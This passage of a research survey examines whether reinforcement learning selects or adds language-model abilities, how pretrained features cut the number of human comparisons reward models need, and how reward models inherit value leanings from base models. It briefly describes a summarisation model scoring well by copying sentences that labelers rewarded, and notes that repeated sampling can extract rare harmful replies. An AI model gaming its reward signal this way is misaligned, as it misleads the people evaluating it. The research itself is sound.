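Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. Better evidence against luck is that the curves also crossed in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess rarely succeeds.

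Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by counting a sample as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. On this measure, a tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its base model at every k they tried, up to 1,024. The result depends on the 8-billion-parameter language model they used to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but such a judge could still mark down a base model's reasoning for being terse or untidy.

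They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of samples reason soundly and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest get it 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.27. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so sound samples get an average weight of +1.4 and unsound ones −0.16. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. This is still selection, because sound reasoning has to appear in the samples first, but it selects for better reasoning as well as better answers.

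Even setting aside lucky guesses, pass@k can credit a model with an ability it rarely shows. With enough attempts, a model that picked tokens at random would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that it would take an astronomically large number of attempts, whereas their base models find correct answers within 128 or 1,024. Even so, a model that finds an answer once in a thousand samples would pass at k = 1,024 nearly two-thirds of the time. A user would almost certainly get a wrong answer from a single attempt, and would need a way to recognise the right one among a thousand. Training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 90% gives that user something they could not use before. Whether the model "already had" the ability depends on how many attempts one is willing to count, so any claim that training selected existing behaviour should include the value of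 k.

### Whether reinforcement learning can combine skills

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, is usually cited as the counterexample to Yue and colleagues. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it shows that long reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model does not. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* explains the earlier results by suggesting that those experiments may have kept to one domain and stopped before real exploration began. They add that it also acknowledges some loss in pass@k. Problems that only the tuned model solves are evidence against pure selection, but the model could have solved them by combining existing skills or by acquiring new ones, and nobody can tell which without knowing what skills the base model had.

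Several groups have therefore built tasks in which they control the skills involved. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, a model first learned functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), which the earlier training had left out. Other results were less positive. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, often above 69% accuracy, but they mostly could not solve problems that needed two skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when supervised training had included two-part chains, but achieved nothing when it had included none, even though the model could solve every part on its own.

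Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, side with Yuan, Chen and colleagues. Answering their questions about invented people requires combining one fact from the model's memory with another from the prompt. Supervised training on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on questions involving a relation absent from training, such as "advisor". Training the two skills separately and then applying reinforcement learning to the combined questions gave much higher accuracy on the unfamiliar relations. They conclude that reinforcement learning synthesised a new skill. However, the separately trained model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so correct responses were not extremely rare to begin with.

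In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether that starting rate is what matters. The task uses two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each. A program checks every intermediate string, so a correct final answer reached through wrong steps gets no credit.

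Qu used supervised training to make six versions of each of three small models. Half the versions learned only F, and half learned F and G separately. Within each half, the versions then saw 0, 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Every version went through the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning with GRPO, repeated with three random seeds. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

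| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

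The models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, yet solved none of the new problems in 64 attempts. Both Qwen models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. After training on a hundred mixed examples, they began to solve some of the problems. Further training raised pass@64 along with pass@1, so it did more than make the models reliably produce answers they could already reach.

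Gemma is the exception, since it went from zero to 50%. Qu checked its training prompts and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, possibly as few as 6 successes in 128,000 samples. After training, it solved new problems on the first attempt 48% of the time. In a test on the 150 new problems alone, the original model would have seemed to lack this ability. Combination here looks like selection of a behaviour that started with a very low probability. This would also explain why similar experiments disagree, since some models may occasionally produce a full solution by chance and others may not.

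*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same dependence on longer chains of string operations. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50%, on half the token budget.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is much weaker. None of Qu's models that knew only F learned G through reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build binary search trees, a way of storing sorted data, and tested them on a related structure that requires one extra operation. The training carried over only weakly. But it is hard to show that a model lacks a skill. Qu's models that learned F and then saw 300 mixed sequences almost always failed when asked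 to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly within some of their solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing skills separately predicts anything beyond what the rate of full solutions already predicts. The experiments also used small models on an artificial task.

The way a task is presented can also affect how much a model gains from fine-tuning. In standard training, a model choosing its next move in a puzzle works from the whole list of earlier moves. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, gave it the current state of the puzzle instead. With the same reinforcement learning algorithm, the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 2.5% to 76% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and from 0.2% to 75% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. Some of what looks like a limit set by pretraining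 therefore comes from how developers pose the problem. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because a separately trained model worked out each new state, and doing so is part of what makes these puzzles hard.

### How much pretraining came first

If the starting probability determines what reinforcement learning appears to do, the effect of reinforcement learning should change over the course of pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning to these copies both directly and after supervised training on worked solutions.

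After 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning already raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When supervised training came first, it produced the gain in pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The same algorithm can therefore appear to add new abilities or only select existing ones, depending on the training that came before. Bansal and colleagues suggest that supervised training had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left little for the model to learn from reinforcement learning.

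Bansal and colleagues go further and call the narrowing largely an artefact of supervised training. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind at large k. The two results may be compatible, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32 and many of the crossings occur at larger k. Reinforcement learning also failed to improve the earliest copies with some random seeds, and the reported gains come from the runs that did improve.

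On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did less well than the usual two stages. The gain from reinforcement learning depended more on the content of the pretraining data than on the size of the model. Quadrupling the number of parameters improved the base model but did not increase the gain, whereas adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased it substantially.

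### From mathematics to human preferences

Of these studies, only *LIMA* asked people which reply they preferred. Applying the others' findings to preference fine-tuning takes some care, because people's choices depend heavily on a reply's manner and helpfulness, and on when the model refuses.

The view that fine-tuning selects existing behaviour is most convincing for the manner in which a model answers. Pretraining text is full of polite explanations and patient answers, so a base model should produce them often enough for fine-tuning to reinforce them. Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA could hold a coherent conversation although its tuning data contained no conversations, and that adding 30 examples made it much better.

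It is less clear whether fine-tuning selects or adds the ability to refuse harmful requests. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of refusing a request in part or in full, and the model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. But it responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Declining politely is a matter of manner, but recognising a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking question takes some understanding of the world. Helpfulness also takes understanding when a reply has to be correct as well as pleasant. The results from mathematics should apply better to such replies, although a person comparing two answers is a less reliable check than a program.

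Pass@k is poorly suited to evaluating assistants. No program can mark a condolence letter as correct, and a user normally reads one reply, not the best of 256. Losing some rare good answers therefore matters little to the user, unless they want variety, such as ten different ideas for a story.

Even rare responses matter when a request is harmful. If preference fine-tuning works mainly by selection, it makes harmful replies less likely but leaves the model able to produce them. Someone seeking dangerous information needs only one such reply, and if the model complies once in 1,000 attempts on average, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one within 1,000 attempts.

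## How pretraining reduces the number of human comparisons

Human comparisons take people's time, so they account for much of the cost of preference fine-tuning. The second premise of the argument for starting from a pretrained model is that a few thousand comparisons can be enough, because the model already represents much of what people base their choices on.

### A new output on a pretrained network

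A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the last layer produces 1,280 numbers per token, and the model normally computes the probabilities of the next token from them. A reward model computes a score from them instead:

r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀

Here the h's are features, the numbers the model computes at the end of the response, and the w's are new weights that start at random values. If some combination of the features already corresponds to how cheerful a passage is, the comparisons are needed only to find that combination.

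A toy reward model has two features, cheerfulness and vividness. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives every pair of texts even odds. A labeler prefers text A, with features (1.0, 0.2), to text B, with features (−1.0, 0.3). The gradient of the log probability of this choice is the probability the model gave to text B times the difference in features, or 0.5 × (2.0, −0.1). One step of size 1 sets the weights to 1.0 and −0.05. Two new texts have cheerfulness of 0.9 and −0.6 and equal vividness. Their scores differ by 1.5, so the model predicts that people will choose the more cheerful one 82% of the time, even if the four texts share no words.

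A reward model without pretrained features might have one weight for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. If two texts are identical except that one has "smiled" and the other has "sighed", comparing them changes only the weights of those two tokens. The model still gives even odds to a new pair that contains neither. It would need comparisons that cover every word that matters, and it still couldn't learn that "not" reverses "happy" in "not happy", because it adds up a separate weight for each token.

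There are also far fewer unknowns in the 1,280 weights on the features than in the whole network, which has about 600,000 times as many. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, so 5,000 choices convey at most 10,000 bits. That is about eight bits for each of the 1,280 weights, but only one for every 77,000 parameters of the network. This count is a rough guide at best, because neural networks often generalise with far more parameters than data, and Ziegler and colleagues trained the whole reward model, not just its new layer. But they made only one pass through the 5,000 comparisons, in batches of eight and at a low learning rate. Those 625 small steps probably changed the pretrained features little.

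### Sentiment from eleven labels

Evidence for such features came two years before the GPT-2 experiments. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a network that OpenAI trained only to predict the text of Amazon product reviews. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the network's features, using sentences that people had marked as positive or negative. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an older neural network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the best earlier system. With all the labels, it reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for an ensemble of 30 models.

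A single unit in the network carried almost all the information about sentiment. This helps explain why so few labels were enough, since ten reliable yes-or-no answers can in principle pick one item out of 1,024. The classifier that needed only 11 examples also had a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which suits a task that depends almost entirely on one feature.

The same network, however, did not noticeably outperform other methods of learning features without labels at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, or at judging the polarity of opinions in another dataset. A supervised system beat it on both tasks. A network trained on reviews has to represent whether the reviewer is pleased, because knowing this helps a great deal in predicting the rest of the review. The number of labels saved probably depends on whether the quality people care about also helps predict the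 pretraining text.

### Style from 5,000 comparisons

For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from novels and had it write the next 24. Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four continuations at a time and picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive", depending on the task. The researchers tuned the model using 5,000 such choices, all among continuations by the untuned model. Labelers then preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, each judged by a majority vote of three people.

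Using more than 5,000 comparisons brought no improvement. The model trained on 5,000 won 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness against one trained on 20,000. Quality fell only with fewer than 5,000, and the researchers considered even 2,500 enough for sentiment. The untuned model was easy to beat because it had not been trained to be cheerful, and the labelers judged only style. Only the KL penalty kept the text coherent, and the sentiment model wrote gibberish without it.

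Labels for a related task were a poor substitute for human comparisons. The researchers trained another version of the policy with a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews as its reward, and labelers preferred the version trained on 5,000 human choices 77% of the time. This suggests that what makes a review positive differs considerably from what makes a scene in a novel happy.

A simulation required more comparisons. The review classifier replaced the human labeler and always chose the continuation it scored highest, and the policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The smaller network may have had poorer features. The standard was also stricter, because the policy had to score well on one particular formula, whereas in the human experiment people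 only had to like the result better.

### Summaries from 60,000 comparisons

Summarising was harder. The models wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens for Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). For each dataset, the researchers collected up to 60,000 human choices among four summaries, most of them while the policy was training. The table shows how often labelers preferred the resulting model to the alternatives.

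| 60,000-label model against | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| The same method with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| The same method with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 labels, all on the untuned model's summaries | 64% | 65% |

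One summarization model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to a program that copies the first three sentences of the source text. The model was also mostly copying: it lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each for untuned GPT-2. They had instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying. These instructions don't explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying because it is quick to spot.

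This result counts against the second premise but doesn't refute it. If the accurate summaries in the training comparisons are mostly copied, a reward model can predict labelers' choices equally well from accuracy or from overlap with the source, and overlap is probably simpler to extract from GPT-2's features. More comparisons of the same kind would not separate the two. Labelers would have to compare good paraphrases with copied sentences, and prefer the paraphrases. The tuned model did copy somewhat selectively. It opened 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting such as "hi". But untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the researchers could not establish that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copied text.

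The effect of more labels is unclear here. The 60,000-label model lost to the 30,000-label one on Reddit and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one on news. The researchers attributed both results to noise. Labeling the current policy's output during training seems to have helped, whereas in the style tasks the timing of the labels made no difference. (The 64% for Reddit in the table comes from the paper's own results table; the paper's text gives 71%.) But collecting labels during training complicated the software, and bad labelers could do damage before anyone noticed them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, pausing after each round of training to label new samples.

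### How often labelers agree

Two labelers shown the same four continuations picked the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for random picks. Researchers agreed with each other more often, 62% and 61% of the time, but that is still low for people who had designed the task. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, which the appendix lists as 44% and 38%.

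This disagreement reduces the information in each choice, and a simple model gives an estimate of how much. Suppose one of the four options is really the best, and each labeler finds it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)²/3. Agreement of 38% implies that q is about 0.56, which means each choice conveys about 0.3 bits out of a possible two. The 5,000 choices about sentiment therefore carried about 1,600 bits, little more than one bit for each of the 1,280 weights. That seems too little to teach a network from scratch what a cheerful sentence is. The estimate is crude, because when two options are about equally good, people can disagree without either being wrong.

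Random disagreement tends to average out over thousands of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this at Anthropic. The company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of two-way comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Yet on a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model, fine-tuned to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging may not be the whole reason, since the model had first trained on votes and edits from the web. Averaging also doesn't remove habits that many labelers share, so if most of them reward copying, more labels teach the reward model to reward it more reliably.

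### Why the policy and the reward model are separate networks

The policy and the reward model both start as copies of the same network, so one network with two outputs could in principle do both jobs. This would save computation, and training the policy might even improve the reward model's features. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times without success. They blamed the imbalance in the data, since the reward model had at most 60,000 labels while the policy trained on 2 million of its own samples. With one pass through each, the policy updates outweigh what the network learns from the labels. Going through the labels many times restores the balance, but the network then starts to memorise them.

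They therefore kept two networks. In runs with fresh labels, they trained the reward model 20 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new random output layer and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. A few thousand labels seem to be enough to adapt pretrained features, but not to preserve them through millions of other updates.

### Pretrained features against random ones

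The 2019 experiments don't show how many labels a reward model would need without pretraining, because none of the reward models started from random weights. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) came closer to an answer in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, which used the video game Bleeding Edge. They trained a 103-million-parameter network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from the screen image alone, then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs from the starting area to one of three launch pads. They wanted the agent to always choose a particular pad.

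A program supplied the preferences. It ranked runs that reached the right pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached none last, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. One type of reward model used the agent's pretrained internal features. Another had the same architecture but received random projections of the screen image, which are fixed, unlearned transformations that preserve some of the image's information. The pretrained features gave higher accuracy on unseen runs at every dataset size, and accuracy with them exceeded 90% after about 100 comparisons. The program compared every pair of runs in a set, so about 15 runs would be enough to supply that many comparisons.

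The comparison supports the premise, but it doesn't establish how many fewer labels pretraining requires. Random projections are a weak baseline, because a network trained from scratch could eventually learn its own features. The agent's features had also been improved by fine-tuning on runs to these same pads. And the program's preferences were always consistent, unlike those of labelers who agree 38% of the time. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person with preferences as clear as the program's could do the labelling in under an hour.

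### When a few thousand comparisons are not enough

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a less successful attempt, by the writer Gwern, to improve generated folk music. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he applied OpenAI's released code to a small GPT-2 that he had trained on tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as letters. Over 23 rounds of training and rating, he compared 7,429 pairs of tunes by ear, which took more than 40 hours. In a final blind test, he preferred the tuned model's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs. That is 44% (he reports 46%), a result that could easily occur by chance if tuning had made no difference.

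Gwern's 7,429 two-way choices are comparable in number to the 5,000 that worked for style, but they hold less information, which partly explains the failure. Each holds at most one bit, and he entered every tie as two ratings, one for each side. He thinks the way he paired the tunes mattered more. The 2019 labelers compared continuations of the same excerpt, whereas he compared unrelated tunes. A reward model learns from the difference between two sets of features, and much of what is irrelevant to quality cancels out when both samples share an opening. Unrelated tunes differ in key, rhythm and length all at once, so it takes many more pairs to find out which of these matter.

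The released code also gave any sample without a full stop a fixed score of −1. This makes sense for sentences, but it applied to nearly every tune until Gwern found and removed the rule. A script rated about 18,000 more pairs, mostly because one of the tunes was invalid or badly repetitive, so the reward model may have learned more about faulty notation than about melody. Even so, the reward model seemed unable to recognise plain repetition, and the policy kept collapsing into a few repeated notes.

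He had started with poetry but gave it up after a few rounds. The poems took too long to rate, and each had different faults, which often required knowledge of the world to notice. He doubted that a reward model could learn to detect such faults from comparisons alone.

One possible cause is the features the network learned in pretraining. Amazon reviews consist mostly of opinions, but a collection of tunes contains no one's opinion of them, so a network trained on tunes may represent what note comes next without representing what makes a tune pleasing. We can't tell from this trial, because there are so many other possible causes. Gwern suspected that he had too few ratings and thought that music might need one to ten million, far more than he could supply. He suggested first training the reward model on comparisons that need no human rater, for instance by pairing real tunes with the output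 of crude generators and always labeling the real tune as better.

### Extra pretraining on votes and edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried a similar idea on text. Between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons, they added a stage that they call preference model pretraining. It uses judgments that people had already left on the web:

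- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, ranked by votes and by whether the questioner had accepted the answer
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments ranked by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of versions of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism

For Stack Exchange, an answer's score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one if the questioner accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4 and an unaccepted answer with one upvote scores 1, so the pair counts as a comparison in which the accepted answer is preferred.

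They then fine-tuned the reward models on much smaller datasets and measured accuracy on seven tasks. One was to predict which of two summaries people preferred, another was to choose the most sensible continuation of an event, and the other five involved ethical judgments. With 500 pairs, the extra stage raised average accuracy significantly in models above about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but by less. This is consistent with the web data standing in for some of the labels. The dependence on size also suggests that small networks learn less from such data that they can apply to new tasks, and the GPT-2 models in the earlier experiments were small by this measure.

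The training objective used on the web data also mattered. When labels were very scarce, a model trained in the extra stage only to rank the pairs did better than one that skipped the stage, but with more labels it eventually did worse. The benefit became consistent when the model also kept learning to predict the better text, token by token. Askell and colleagues suspect that ranking alone lets a network rely on trivial cues such as length and word frequency, and that next-token prediction forces it to use more substantial features of the language. If they are right, this is some of the best evidence for the premise, because it ties the reduction in labels to the pretraining task itself.

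The researchers also got better results by replacing each ranked pair with two simpler comparisons. The better text had to score higher with the word "good" in front than with "bad" in front, and the worse text had to do the reverse. Compared with training on the rankings, this raised accuracy by about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that what wins votes on Stack Exchange differs from what makes a good summary, so a model that has learned a detailed ranking must partly unlearn it. They tested this by training on one arbitrary order of made-up symbols and then on another. The more the two orders differed, the less the first stage of training helped, and eventually it did harm.

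The 8.3 million web pairs are also human judgments, although nobody had to commission them. Ordinary pretraining text also contains many reviews, arguments and corrections. Pretraining reduces the number of new comparisons developers must pay for partly by drawing on these existing judgments, including any biases they contain.

### Why the datasets have grown

Although pretraining saves many labels, datasets have grown as pretrained models have improved. The table lists label counts from 2017 to 2024. One entry comes from a set of ranked summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020 and Askell and colleagues reused.

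| Year | Work | Task | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Games and simulated robots | 15 minutes to 5 hours of feedback for most tasks | People |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | One style of fiction | 5,000 (four-way) | Paid labelers |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 (four-way) | Paid labelers |
| 2019–20 | Gwern | Folk tunes | 7,429 | One person |
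| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 93,000 | Paid labelers |
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Extra pretraining stage | 8.3 million | Web users' votes and edits |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | General assistant | 162,000 | Paid crowdworkers |
| 2023 | Zhou and colleagues | General assistant | None (1,000 example responses) | – |
| 2024 | Jelley and colleagues | One route in a video game | About 100 | A program |

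No language model judged any of these comparisons. When developers do use one as a judge, the size of a dataset is a poor measure of how much work people did, so human and AI labels need to be counted separately.

The raw counts overstate the growth. Each choice of the best of four responses ranks it above three others, so 60,000 four-way choices give 180,000 pairwise preferences. That is slightly more than the 162,000 that Bai and colleagues collected for an assistant that answers questions, edits documents and discusses plans. The later project covered a much wider range of tasks with about as many pairs, but it also used a much larger network, with 52 billion parameters, and the extra pretraining stage, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

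The tasks have also changed. Training for a single style of fiction took 5,000 comparisons, but a general assistant has to get many behaviours right, and some of them conflict. Bai and colleagues collected 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse reply in each pair. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal is right for a dangerous request but useless for a harmless one. Labels for one behaviour can therefore make a reward model less accurate on another, even when its features are good. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

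A weakness of this defence is that there is no agreed way to count behaviours. At 5,000 comparisons each, 162,000 would cover about 32 behaviours, and a defender can always say that an assistant has more. Zhou and colleagues' LIMA also acquired an assistant's general manner without any comparisons, so the labels in larger projects must mostly contribute something else, such as finer judgments of quality.

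Developers also collect more labels because additional labels keep improving the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 160,000 comparisons to 2.56 million adds about as much accuracy as going from 10,000 to 160,000. This curve has no clear stopping point, so the size of a dataset reflects the developer's budget as well as the minimum the method requires.

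Better policies also make comparisons harder. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Such pairs are rarer in the training data, the two responses differ less, and telling them apart may take more skill. Crowdworkers, whom the researchers did not expect to do much fact-checking, also made mistakes, and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. On a test the researchers had written, the reward model made its worst mistake on a question about how American presidential elections work. It scored a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than one that admitted ignorance. More comparisons from people who don't check such facts would be unlikely to correct this mistake.

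## Values that reward models inherit from pretraining

A few thousand comparisons cover only some of the cases a reward model will have to score. In the remaining cases, the features it learned in pretraining determine the score.

Suppose two pretrained networks each have a single feature. In network A, the feature is a reply's clarity plus half of how much the reply is about freedom. In network B, it is clarity plus half of how much the reply is about love. Labelers prefer clear replies (clarity 1) to muddled ones (clarity −1), and none of the replies mentions freedom or love. Starting from a weight of zero, one gradient step of size 1 gives both reward models a weight of 1, and both predict the labelers' choices with a probability of 88%. But for the equally clear one-word answers "Freedom" and "Love", the model built on A gives a 62% probability that "Freedom" is preferred, and the model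 built on B gives the same probability for "Love". Training on more comparisons of the same kind widens the disagreement. At a weight of 3, both models predict the labelers' choices almost perfectly, but the probabilities they give for "Freedom" and "Love", respectively, rise to 82%.

Real networks have many more features, but the problem is similar. If training changes only the output layer, comparisons change the scores of an unlabelled pair only to the extent that its two responses differ in the same features as the labelled pairs do, and pretraining determines which features those are.

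### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a way to look for such leanings, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores shows which one-token replies a reward model rates highest and lowest, regardless of how likely any policy would be to write them.

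One study tested ten open models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The same developer had trained two of them on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest.

Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. In a regression that also included leaderboard position, base model had a coefficient of only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. However, the effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in this sample, because the three largest Gemma models also held the three highest positions.

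### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically on the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They took their words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

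They also wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half used every combination of three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of asking for a single word. For each prompt, they ranked the dictionary words by reward and took the median rank of each category.

When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium. Two normal distributions that far apart overlap a great deal, and a random draw from the higher one is larger than one from the lower about 61% of the time.

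Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

Word frequency is another possible explanation. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that many of these reward models gave higher scores to words that are common in English, even after allowing for how positive the words were. If agency words scored higher only because they were more familiar to Llama, they should score higher on both kinds of prompt, but the ranking reverses. Frequency is a more plausible explanation for the results from a second word list, which covers five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity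 higher, on prompts about both the best thing and the worst, so these differences may have little to do with values.

### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited this leaning, it should also appear in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. They found the same split, including the reversal on negative prompts, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

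They also looked for the words on which the two models differed most. The log ratio of the two probabilities is a poor guide by itself, because it can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9 but the weighted score is only 0.0000035. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the log ratio is 1.4 and the weighted score is 0.35. To test the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

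Among the 85,517 tokens that the two instruction-tuned models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. These pairings make it unlikely that the result is an accident of two small models, although they are not independent, since models in the same family share much of their training.

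### Training on identical comparisons

The leaderboard models differed in training as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and one from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings within each pair. One pair used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a different dataset.

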